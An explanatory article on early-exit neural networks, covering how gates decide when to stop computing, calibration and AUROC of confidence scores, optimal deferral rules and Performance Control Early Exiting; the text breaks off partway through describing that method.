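# Early-exit networks that predict their own errors to decide when to stop computing

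## What an early-exit network is and what it means for it to know its own error probability

An early-exit network is a deep neural network that can return its answer before all of its layers have run. An ordinary network does the same amount of computation for every input, whether it is a clear photograph of a horse or one taken from an odd angle in poor light. An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through, and computation stops at one of them if its answer seems good enough. Researchers developed the idea between 2016 and 2019, mainly for image classification, to reduce the time and energy that large networks use on phones and in data centres, and have since applied it to language models.

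The correct answer to a new input is not available while the network runs, so the decision to stop has to be based on an estimate of how likely the current answer is to be wrong. Most systems use the classifier's own confidence as that estimate. Some train a separate small model, called an error predictor, to produce a better one.

### Layers, classifiers and exits

A deep network is a chain of functions called layers. Layer i computes a list of numbers, the representation h_i, from the output of layer i−1. In a network that sorts images into classes, the last layer produces one number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are positive and add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

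*Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) explains how to add early exits to a network. A designer picks some of the middle layers and feeds the representation at each one into a small output network, called an intermediate classifier, which is usually one or two layers deep. The original chain of layers is called the backbone. An exit is a point where computation can stop and the network can output an answer, and the last exit is the end of the backbone. Each earlier exit has a gate, which is a rule or a small network that determines whether to stop there or run more layers.

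The early representations in image networks are very large. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) found in *Shallow-Deep Networks* that attaching classifiers directly to them made the whole network up to 18 times bigger, but with the representations shrunk first, it was at most 3 times bigger. They placed six classifiers at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation, a layout that needs no tuning.

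Designers can freeze the backbone and train only the added classifiers, which is quick and leaves the final answers unchanged. But the early classifiers then tend to be weak, because they rely on representations that weren't trained for early answers. Training the backbone and classifiers together, on a weighted sum of all the classifiers' errors, improves the early answers but can make the last one worse. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that adding a single intermediate classifier to a standard residual network lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%. Their own architecture, MSDNet, largely avoids this loss by connecting every layer to all later ones, so that later layers can bypass features that the early classifiers have distorted.

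Suppose a network has three exits, after a quarter of the computation, after half of it, and at the end, and its gates stop the computation when confidence exceeds 0.8. Given a photograph of a bird against a blue sky, the classifier at exit 1 assigns 0.55 to "airplane" and 0.35 to "bird", so the computation continues. The classifier at exit 2 assigns 0.86 to "bird", and the network stops with the right answer after half the computation. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would have stopped at exit 1 and answered "airplane", while with a threshold of 0.9 it would have continued to exit 3, quite possibly reaching the same answer as exit 2 with twice the computation. *Zero Time Waste* (Wołczyk, Wójcik et al., 2021) shows several photographs of birds that early classifiers mistook for airplanes because of sharp edges and grey silhouettes, with enough confidence to stop before later layers could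 correct the mistake.

### Counting cost and drawing the curve

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the number of elementary arithmetic steps that one input requires. Some count multiply-adds instead, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Because conventions differ, it is convenient to express computation as a fraction of what the full network uses. An early-exit network's average computation is the share of inputs leaving at each exit times the computation needed to reach that exit, summed over all exits. If 4/7 of all images leave at exit 1 of the network above, 2/7 at exit 2 and 1/7 at exit 3, the average is 4/7 × 0.25 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 1 = 3/7, or about 43% of the full network's computation.

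The intermediate classifiers add computation, and an input that runs through the whole network uses all of them. The added computation is usually small, but it can't always be ignored. In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, a MobileNet with simple early exits scored 0.4 points below the original network with exactly as much computation on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. FLOPs are also only a proxy for time, because a graphics processor handles images in batches and a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

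*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017; first presented in 2016) avoided that problem by timing one image at a time. It tested a three-exit version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The network's gates used entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is near zero when one class holds almost all the probability. The network classified 65.6% of the images at exit 1, 25.2% at exit 2 and 9.2% at the end. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.2%, and the time per image on a processor fell from 9.6 to 6.3 milliseconds. A version of the deeper ResNet lost 1.5 points of accuracy but ran 1.9 times as fast.

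The usual gate is an even simpler threshold rule. The network stops at the first exit whose confidence exceeds a set value τ, and the last classifier answers if none does. With τ above 1, no input leaves early. Lowering τ lets more inputs leave sooner, which reduces computation but usually increases mistakes. Each value of τ gives one average amount of computation and one accuracy, and researchers compare early-exit systems by the curve these points form. To meet a given computing budget, Huang and colleagues assume that the same fraction q of the inputs reaching any exit will leave there, which makes the share leaving at exit k proportional to (1−q)^(k−1)·q. They solve for the q that uses the whole budget, then set a separate threshold at each exit so that the matching share of a held-out set (labelled images not used in training) leaves there. The 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 above come from q = 0.5.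 At a budget of 1.7 billion FLOPs per image on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, their network was right about 75% of the time, about 6 percentage points more than a residual network using the same amount of computation.

A few points from Kaya and colleagues' curves for the VGG-16 network show the typical shape. In each pair, the first accuracy is for a frozen backbone and the second is for joint training.

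| Data set | Full network | At most 25% of cost | At most 50% | At most 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 84.0 / 85.4 | 92.8 / 93.2 | 93.2 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9 | 53.3 / 55.5 | 68.9 / 72.5 | 72.5 / 74.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6 | 34.4 / 36.8 | 44.2 / 56.2 | 58.5 / 63.1 |

Dropping half the computation barely reduces performance on the easy task, but lowers it by 14 points on the hard task when the backbone is frozen. Joint training recovers most of that loss.

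These architectures are now dated. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 publications on early exits in computer vision up to September 2025, and the newer ones build on transformers, learn their gates by reinforcement learning, or train the early classifiers to imitate the last one. The survey does not tabulate results, because the field has no standard test and a fair comparison would mean re-implementing nearly everything. For text, *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) lists much the same design choices as *BranchyNet* did: where to put the exits, what classifier to use, how to train it and when to stop. Confidence thresholds remain the most common way to decide when to stop, according to *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025). They are also popular in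 model cascades, where separate models take the place of exits, partly because they require no retraining, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out.

### Right early, and sometimes wrong later

Early exits can save computation because a network often reaches the right answer before its final layer. Kaya and colleagues attached six classifiers to a frozen VGG-16 and measured at which exit each Tiny ImageNet test image was first classified correctly. For 24% of the images it was exit 1. The next five exits added 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4%, and the final classifier another 4%. No classifier got the remaining 25% right. If every image could stop at its first right answer, and those never classified correctly ran to the end, the average computation as a fraction of the full network's would be 0.24 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.75 +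 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 1 ≈ 0.57, a saving of 43%. Easier tasks allow larger savings. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the full depth, and perfect stopping would have cut computation by 73%.

More surprisingly, further layers can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The same VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images, but for 16 of those 41 percentage points an earlier classifier had been right. Accuracy would have been 75% instead of 59% if the network had kept every correct answer it produced along the way. Kaya and colleagues call this overthinking, and found that up to half of the images their networks misclassified had been classified correctly at an earlier exit. In one example, exit 1 recognised a banana by its overall shape, but the final classifier chose ice cream, apparently because of the peeled top.

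Another test used a network that an attacker had sabotaged in training, so that a small white square in the corner of any image made it answer "dog". On images with the square, the fourth intermediate classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. A confidence threshold of 0.8 restored accuracy on these images to 84%, because most of them exited before the sabotaged layers took effect.

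These figures are upper bounds, because they count an image as correct if any exit classified it correctly, even by luck, and assume a perfect rule for choosing which answer to keep. Wołczyk and colleagues report that over 60% of one VGG-16's mistakes were avoidable, although the improvement they give, from 71.5% to 82.9% accuracy, removes only 40% of the errors. Real gates recover much less, partly because of a pattern Kaya and colleagues found in the network's confidence. Images that were classified correctly at an early exit and incorrectly later had an average confidence of about 0.3 when the answer was correct, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. A confidence threshold therefore tends to send these images on to the later layers that get them wrong.

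### The error probability and its stand-in

Ideally, a gate would decide whether to stop based on the error probability of the current exit's answer, meaning the chance that the exit's classifier is wrong on this particular input. *Predicting Probabilities of Error to Combine Quantization and Early Exiting* (Regol, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) defines this probability for a classifier f and an input x as PE(f(x) | x) = 1 − Pr(Y = f(x) | x), where Y is the correct label. Each exit has its own error probability. A gate at exit 1 may also need those of exits 2 and 3, since running more layers is worthwhile only if the later exits are likely to do better.

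The error probability for a single input can't be observed directly. A labelled photograph shows only whether the classifier was right on that photograph. Most photographs also have a definite correct label, so given the whole input, the classifier is either right or wrong. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 arise because the gate uses less than the whole input, typically the class probabilities at its exit. An error predictor can learn how often the classifier is wrong among inputs that give the gate the same information, using a held-out set where the classifier's mistakes are known. Teerapittayanon and colleagues suggested something similar, a small network at each exit that takes in the class probabilities and predicts whether the classification is correct. They saw it as a way to adjust thresholds to new data and left it for later work.

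A classifier's confidence takes no extra computation to obtain and seems to give its error probability. If the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, 1 − confidence would be the error probability of the current exit, though it would give no figure for exits that have not run. Training does not guarantee that the outputs match the true probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a large network ends up classifying nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence in them. This extra confidence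 is not justified on new inputs. Intermediate classifiers are often overconfident too, sometimes more so.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs for which it outputs a confidence of 0.8, and the same holds at every other level: Pr(answer correct | confidence = p) = p. To check this on a finite sample, researchers sort the inputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it.

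The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A classifier might report a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of 100 inputs and be right on 48 of them, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40, it might report 0.6 and be right on 24, an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE would then be 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06. All of the error comes from the 0.9 group, but ECE alone doesn't show this, so it helps to look at reliability diagrams as well, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) does. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others within a wide bin.

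The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen to fit a held-out set as well as possible. A T above 1 pulls the class probabilities closer together and lowers confidence. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. If the example has two classes, T = 1.6 turns 0.9 into 0.80, which is right, and 0.6 into 0.56, which is slightly too low. The ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.02. Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 4% and 10% before scaling on most of the data sets and networks they tried. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

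Later work has qualified both findings. According to the literature review in *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training methods for calibration, a 2021 comparison found that two newer architectures, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, are highly accurate and well calibrated. Also according to the review, a 2019 study found that networks adjusted with temperature scaling and similar methods are less well calibrated than reported.

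### Why calibration is not enough

A gate has to distinguish between inputs, and a calibrated classifier doesn't necessarily help with that. Suppose a different classifier also gets 72 of the same 100 inputs right, and reports a confidence of 0.72 on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but a threshold rule can't use its confidence to choose which inputs to stop, because any τ below 0.72 stops all of them and any τ above it stops none.

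AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The constant classifier scores 0.5, since every pair is a tie. The classifier with the ECE of 0.06 has 48 right and 12 wrong answers at 0.9, and 24 right and 16 wrong at 0.6. Of the 72 × 28 = 2,016 possible pairs, 48 × 16 = 768 are in the correct order and 48 × 12 + 24 × 16 = 960 are ties, so its AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016 ≈ 0.62. That is modest, but this classifier is better suited to a gate than the constant one, despite its worse calibration, because a threshold of 0.8 stops computation on 60 inputs with 80% accuracy and continues it on 40 inputs with only 60% accuracy.

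Temperature scaling does not change that 0.62, because with two classes it changes the confidences but not their order. With more classes the order can change a little, and a network whose exits share one threshold may gain something from giving each exit its own temperature. In practice the gain is small. Kubaty and colleagues scaled the intermediate classifiers of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 and cut their average ECE from 0.21 to 0.02. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 71.9% at a quarter of the full computation and did not improve at three quarters.

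A gate that weighs the risk of error against the computation needed for more layers depends on the size of the confidence scores as well as their order. If two exits have confidences of 0.72 and 0.92 and both are 10 points too high, their order is still correct, but their error probabilities are 0.38 and 0.18 instead of 0.28 and 0.08. Later layers therefore have more room to improve accuracy than the scores suggest.

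## The best exit decision when every error probability is known

If a gate had the true error probability of every exit for each input, an exact formula would give the best exit decision. No real gate has these probabilities, but the formula shows that a real gate should estimate how much the error probability would fall if more layers ran.

### Two exits

Suppose a network has one early exit and a final classifier, with error probabilities PE₁(x) and PE₂(x) on an input x. To compare errors with computation, the designer chooses a weight λ, the amount of error that one unit of computation is worth. The computation needed to continue is then worth c = λ × (computation in the remaining layers). If λ is 0.2 for one run of the full network, and half of the network still has to run, c is 0.10, so continuing on ten inputs is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one error.

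Stopping on x has an expected loss of PE₁(x), and continuing has an expected loss of PE₂(x) + c. The gate should therefore continue only if

PE₁(x) − PE₂(x) > c,

that is, only if the fall in error probability exceeds the cost of continuing. Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues at Google proved that this rule is optimal in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* Their proof starts from a system that always stops at the first classifier, so its average loss is that classifier's error rate. Letting an input x continue changes the loss by PE₂(x) + c − PE₁(x). The choice for one input has no effect on any other, so the best rule continues on exactly those inputs where the change is negative. The proof concerns two separate models in a cascade, but it assumes nothing about their training or quality, and two exits of one network fit it equally well.

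Many designers have a computing budget instead of a cost weight c, for example that at most 30% of inputs may continue. The best rule then ranks the inputs by how much continuing would reduce their error probability and continues on the 30% with the largest reductions. The smallest reduction among those inputs acts as c, so each budget corresponds to some value of c.

Here are three inputs with c = 0.10.

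| Input | Early error | Final error | Loss if the gate stops | Loss if it continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 | stop |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | continue |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | stop |

If the early classifier is perfectly calibrated, its confidences are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.8 stops on A and continues on B and C, for a total loss of 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.93. The best rule continues only on B, for a total of 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85. No other threshold does better than 0.8, since stopping on everything totals 1.10, continuing only on C totals 1.18, and continuing on everything totals 1.01. The whole gap of 0.08 comes from C, where continuing lowers the error by only 0.02 but adds 0.10 to the loss for computation. In general, a wrong decision raises the loss by the absolute difference between the fall in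 error and c, so mistakes on borderline inputs add little.

Inputs A and C have the same fall in error, 0.02, even though the early classifier is almost certainly right on A and probably wrong on C. A threshold stops on A and continues on C.

### Futile inputs

The two classifiers can both be right, both be wrong, or disagree in either direction. When both are right or both are wrong, the contributions to PE₁ and PE₂ cancel, which leaves

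PE₁ − PE₂ = Pr(only the final answer is right) − Pr(only the early answer is right).

Continuing raises accuracy by the share of inputs that later layers correct, minus the share that they change from right to wrong. It doesn't help with futile inputs, which the current classifier and all later ones get wrong. These inputs account for much of the computation that threshold rules waste, because early classifiers often have low confidence on them, so the rule sends them through the rest of the network.

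With perfect stopping on Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 would use an average of 57% of the full network's computation. This average includes full runs for the 25% of images that no classifier got right. Stopping those images at exit 1 would reduce the average to 0.566 − 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.35 of a full run, with no loss of accuracy. The Early-Exit Failure Prediction system trains its gates to stop on such inputs.

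### Chow's rule

The two-exit rule extends one from C. K. Chow, who in papers from 1957 and 1970 studied character-recognition systems that may decline to answer, for a smaller penalty than an error carries. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the error probability exceeds the penalty for declining. If that penalty is 0.10, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) traces later work on such systems back to Chow.

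Setting PE₂ = 0 in the two-exit rule gives Chow's rule, so a confidence threshold is the best rule when the final classifier never errs. It is also the best rule when the final classifier has the same error probability e on every input, which only moves the cut-off from c to c + e. Real final classifiers err more often on some inputs than on others, and how much this harms the threshold rule depends on which inputs those are.

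### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which a threshold on the early error probability works as well as the best rule, which uses a threshold on the fall in error from continuing. If both quantities rank the inputs in the same order, the two rules continue on the same inputs for any compute budget and so reach the same accuracy, although their cut-offs differ.

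Ranking inputs by early error can give the same order as ranking them by the fall in error, even if the final classifier is more accurate on some inputs than on others. If its error probability were always a third of the early one, the fall would always be two thirds of the early error, and the two orders would match. Many ordinary tasks are probably close to this, with some inputs harder for both classifiers but the deeper one making fewer errors on them. That would explain why researchers have so often found that simple thresholds do as well as more elaborate methods. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' tests, a tiny network with two hidden units passed handwritten digits to a highly accurate 56-layer residual network, and a threshold was competitive with rules trained for the purpose.

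The condition concerns the true error probability. If a classifier's confidence predicts its own mistakes poorly, that is a separate problem, and a perfect final classifier does not solve it.

### When confidence misleads

The order can break down in at least three situations. One is when the later classifier is a specialist, very good on some inputs and poor on the rest. Passing on the inputs in which the early exit has low confidence then sends the specialist inputs that it handles even worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues built an example from ImageNet, in which 119 of the 1,000 classes are dogs. They trained the early model, a MobileNet V2, on all classes, and the later model, a larger EfficientNet B0, on all the dog images but only a fraction of the others.

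They first compared a confidence threshold with a rule that uses the difference between the two models' confidences. The second rule saves no computation because it runs both models on every image, but it suggests how much a better gate could gain. When the later model had trained on all the non-dog images, the two rules performed about the same. When the later model had trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold did clearly worse because it kept sending non-dog images to that model. The later model's own confidence can also be misleading, because a version trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident about pictures of other things.

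Training an early-exit network's gates and classifiers together encourages each classifier to specialise in the inputs that reach it, as Liu and colleagues point out, even if no one intends this. A later classifier may therefore see few easy inputs in training.

Confidence is also a poor guide to when to exit under label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. If the labels of some classes are random, neither classifier can learn those classes. The early classifier has low confidence on inputs from them, so a confidence threshold sends these inputs to the later classifier, which does no better. These inputs are like C in the example above. To test this, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave a random label to every training image from 10 or 25 of the classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The early model was an 8-layer residual network and the later one had 14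 layers.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, can also change the order. The experiment here used long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, in which 50 or 75 of the classes had only 50 training images each instead of 500. The test set had equal numbers of images from every class. The early model again had 8 layers. The later one had 56 and did better on the rare classes, so the gain from continuing depended on both the class and the early model's confidence. Corrupted images are another kind of shift, and according to *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), earlier work on cascades has mostly used clean data similar to the training set.

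Language models can also have low confidence in cases where a second attempt doesn't help. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes chains of three models that check text for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). The most accurate model goes first, and each model passes its least confident cases to the next. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20–30% of its cases, and fell when it passed on more. For another type, passing on cases lowered accuracy at every rate. Low confidence indicated that the first model might be wrong, but the next model was often no better on those cases.

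### Learning to predict the fall in error

A useful gate has to estimate how much the later layers would reduce the error without running them. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to do this on a held-out set of 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet, where they could run both models and compare the answers with the correct labels. The network's inputs are the early model's ten largest class probabilities, their entropy and the predicted class. It has two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and trains in a few minutes. The researchers tried three training targets.

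| Name | What the network learns to predict | When the gate continues |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the later model is right, −1 if only the early model is right, 0 otherwise | prediction exceeds c |
| Diff-Prob | later model's probability for the correct class, minus the early model's | prediction exceeds c |
| MaxProb | later model's confidence | prediction minus early confidence exceeds c |

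Diff-01 is closest to the theory. A network that minimises squared error learns the average target among inputs that look the same to it, and the average of the Diff-01 target is the fall in error probability. Suppose 100 held-out images look the same as input B. The early model is wrong on 45 of them and the later model on 10, so the targets average (45 − 10)/100 = 0.35. MaxProb relies on the later model's confidence being a fair measure of its accuracy, which isn't true of the dog specialist. With any of these targets, the designer can change c after training without retraining.

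A poor estimate of the fall increases the average loss by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimate. An error of 0.05 therefore adds at most 0.10. This is a weak guarantee, since 0.10 was the entire penalty for continuing in the example above, but the limit shrinks to zero as the estimate improves.

In the dog experiment, all three learned rules were more accurate than a threshold when the later model was a specialist, especially when few images could continue. With noisy labels, they were more accurate over a wide range of budgets because they learned to stop on images where the early model's confidence was extremely low, whereas a threshold sends those images on. Diff-01 also did much better than a threshold on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 60% label noise. The learned rules kept their advantage in a cascade of three models on noisy CIFAR-100. In the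 long-tailed experiments, Diff-01 had the clearest gains because it picked out images from the rare classes and sent them on.

The gains disappeared in the standard versions of the same tasks. A confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules when the later model had trained on all of ImageNet, or when CIFAR-100 had its usual balanced classes. Jitkrittum and colleagues give two reasons why learning may add nothing. If the later model's outputs are the true class probabilities, the early model is already trained to estimate the same probabilities, and a small network that receives only the early model's outputs is unlikely to improve on them. If the early outputs carry no information about when the later model will fail, the best prediction of the later model's accuracy is a constant, which reduces the learned rule to a confidence threshold.

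Learned rules can also overfit, fitting accidents of the held-out set that don't carry over to new inputs. When the later model had trained on all the dogs and 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict. Diff-01 then did well on the data used to fit it but failed on the test images, even though its network was tiny. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem on artificial data, where their classifiers reached their best accuracy quickly but the part that chose between them needed many more labelled examples.

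These experiments all used separate image classifiers. Exits that share a backbone also share early features, so their gains may well be larger or smaller.

*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A small classifier predicts the probability that the small language model is wrong and the large one right, and the question goes to the large model if that probability is high enough. This target leaves out cases where the small model is right and the large one wrong. If only the large model is right on 20% of some group of questions and only the small model is right on 5%, the predicted gain would be 0.20, but error would fall by 0.15.

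### More than two exits

With several exits, let C_k be the total cost of reaching exit k. If the gate had to settle on one exit for each input, the best choice would be the one with the smallest sum

C_k + PE_k(x).

With two exits, this rule means comparing the fall in error with c. Layers that have already run add the same amount to every sum, so they don't affect the choice. QuEE, which Regol and colleagues built around predicted error probabilities, applies this rule at each gate.

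The gate has to consider all the later exits, because looking only at the next one can make it stop too early. Suppose the error probabilities at three exits are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10, and each step to the next exit adds a compute penalty of 0.05 to the loss. Going from exit 1 to exit 2 lowers the error probability by 0.02, which is less than the penalty. But continuing to exit 3 gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, half the 0.40 from stopping at exit 1.

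Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, developed this point for cascades of language models. After each model answers, their method updates its estimates of the quality and cost of every longer chain of models, and continues if any chain offers a better balance of the two than stopping. They prove that a threshold is equivalent to this method only if its decisions could also be reached by using the same estimates for the later models on every question, which is close to the constant-error case above.

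The scores below are from a comparison of the two approaches on several tests. Each score is the area under the curve of quality against cost, in percent, so it averages over many budgets. The baseline is the straight line between the best individual models, which a system could reach by choosing between them at random.

| Test | Baseline | Threshold | All later models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
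| RouterBench, five models, medium noise | 69.2 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| SWE-Bench, ten models | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma models | 61.7 | 54.3 | 62.8 |

The gain is largest on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The experiment assumed that the system could run the correct tests on each proposed fix, so an answer's quality was simply pass or fail. A threshold can then either accept every first answer or keep going until a fix passes, which means running all ten models on every bug that none of them can fix. The method that compares all the later models can stop when the remaining ones are unlikely to succeed. Real systems rarely have a perfect check on their answers, so the SWE-Bench gain is optimistic. For RouterBench, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated quality by adding random noise to the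 true values, and at the highest noise level the gain over a threshold with three models shrank to about a quarter of a point.

### Deciding again at the next exit

Choosing the exit with the smallest sum is the best rule only if the gate must choose an exit in advance. A gate in an early-exit network can instead continue to the next exit and use the new information about the input to choose again.

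Suppose the answer at exit 1 has an error probability of 0.30. Reaching exit 2 costs 0.06, and going on to exit 3 costs a further 0.10. At exit 2, the gate will learn which of two equally likely cases applies. In the easy case, the error probability is 0.04 at both exit 2 and exit 3. In the hard case, it is 0.52 at exit 2 and 0.28 at exit 3. Seen from exit 1, the average error probability is therefore 0.28 at exit 2 and 0.16 at exit 3. A gate that commits now has three options:

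- Stop at exit 1, with a loss of 0.30.
- Go to exit 2 and stop there, with a loss of 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.
- Go all the way to exit 3, with a loss of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

Stopping is the best of the three options, but a gate can do better by continuing to exit 2 and deciding there whether to go on. In the easy case it stops at exit 2, with a further loss of 0.04. In the hard case it goes on, with a further loss of 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38. The average loss is 0.06 + (0.04 + 0.38)/2 = 0.27. The gate's error probability is 0.16, the same as at exit 3, but it runs the last layers only half the time.

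The general method is to work backwards from the last exit. Let V_t be the smallest expected loss from exit t onwards, given everything the gate knows there. At the last exit T, V_T = PE_T. At every earlier exit,

V_t = min(PE_t, c_{t+1} + E[V_{t+1}]),

where c_{t+1} is the cost of the next step and E averages over what the next exit might reveal. The gate continues if the second term is smaller. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the depth of a network as a problem of this kind and uses the same backward calculation, which mathematicians call the Snell envelope, with rewards in place of losses. Liu and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for cascades with any number of classifiers, assuming that the newest representation contains everything the earlier ones could add about the label.

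Committing to an exit in advance can never beat deciding again at each exit, because a gate that decides again can always follow the committed plan. A gate that compares only the committed sums, repeating the comparison at each exit, therefore sometimes stops too early but never continues when it should stop. Dekoninck and colleagues' method also replans after every model, but when it looks ahead, it counts the full cost of each chain of models and ignores the possibility of stopping partway.

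The backward rule needs better predictions than the committed one. If exit 2 always had an error probability of 0.28 and exit 3 always 0.16, the averages in the example would be the same, but continuing would have a loss of 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.32 and the gate should stop. A predictor that gives only the average error at each later exit can't distinguish this case from the example, so the gate also needs an estimate of how much the next exit is likely to reveal. This problem doesn't arise with only two exits, because there is only one decision to make.

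Liu and colleagues illustrated the difference with artificial data, three classifiers and a penalty of 0.05 for each step. The best first gate had to allow for the second gate's decision, so it did not simply follow the classifier with the lowest sum of penalty and error for each input. When they trained the classifiers and gates together, the gates learned nearly the same boundaries as the exact calculation.

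Training them together is hard because an answer is either right or wrong, so small changes to the network usually leave the number of errors unchanged and provide no gradient to follow. *Is the acquisition worth the cost?* (Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives a smoother substitute, a hinge loss, for two classifiers and a gate, and proves that minimising it also minimises the combined penalty for errors and computation. Liu and colleagues extended the result to any number of exits, but their guarantee weakens quickly as exits are added. With T exits and K classes, the true loss can exceed its minimum by up to 2^(T−1) × (K−1) times as much as the substitute exceeds its own, a factor of 144 for five exits and ten classes. The factor is this large when every gate is exactly undecided, and falls to K − 1 when every gate is fully decisive. The proof also requires the representations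 to stay fixed during training, so it covers a frozen backbone but not one trained along with its exits.

### Returning to an earlier answer

The rules so far return the answer of the exit where computation stops. Yang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2025), in *T-TAMER*, studied gates with recall, which can return the answer of any exit they have passed. This could help when later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their best rule also comes from a backward calculation, done before the network goes into use, which gives an index for each exit and each possible loss there. The gate stops as soon as the smallest loss so far is no higher than the index for the next exit, and returns the answer that had that loss. They prove that no rule without foresight does better, provided that each exit's loss depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In practice the gate can't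 observe the true loss, so it has to use a stand-in, such as one based on confidence.

They also argue that recall is necessary, because the loss of a rule without it can be any number of times higher than that of an oracle that knows every outcome in advance. In one version of their example, exit 1 always has a loss of 0.01, and exit 2 has a loss of 0 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. Any rule without recall averages 0.01, while the oracle averages 0.001. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with recall also do far worse than the oracle in this example, and they compare those rules with the best rule without foresight instead. Their proof therefore doesn't establish how much recall helps, which depends on how often later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one and whether the gate can detect this.

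## Looking up accuracy from confidence: Performance Control Early Exiting

The simplest error predictor is a table. For each exit, it lists how often the classifier was right on held-out inputs at each level of confidence, and the gate uses that accuracy in place of the confidence. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues call this method Performance Control Early Exiting (PCEE) in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024). They presented it at an ICML workshop and released a longer preprint in December 2024. No journal or main-conference version seems to have followed, since Kubaty and colleagues still cited the preprint in May 2026.

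### How the table works

Mofakhami and colleagues put a classifier after every layer and train the classifiers and backbone together. They hold out 10% of the training images for the CIFAR data sets (5,000 images) and 4% for ImageNet, and run every held-out image through the whole network. For each exit, they sort the images into 50 bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. They store the result, which is the exit's reliability diagram, as a lookup table.

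The designer chooses one accuracy threshold, δ, for all exits. For each new input, the network then repeats these steps:

1. Run the next layer and its classifier, which gives an answer and a confidence.
2. Find the bin of this exit's table that contains the confidence, and look up the accuracy.
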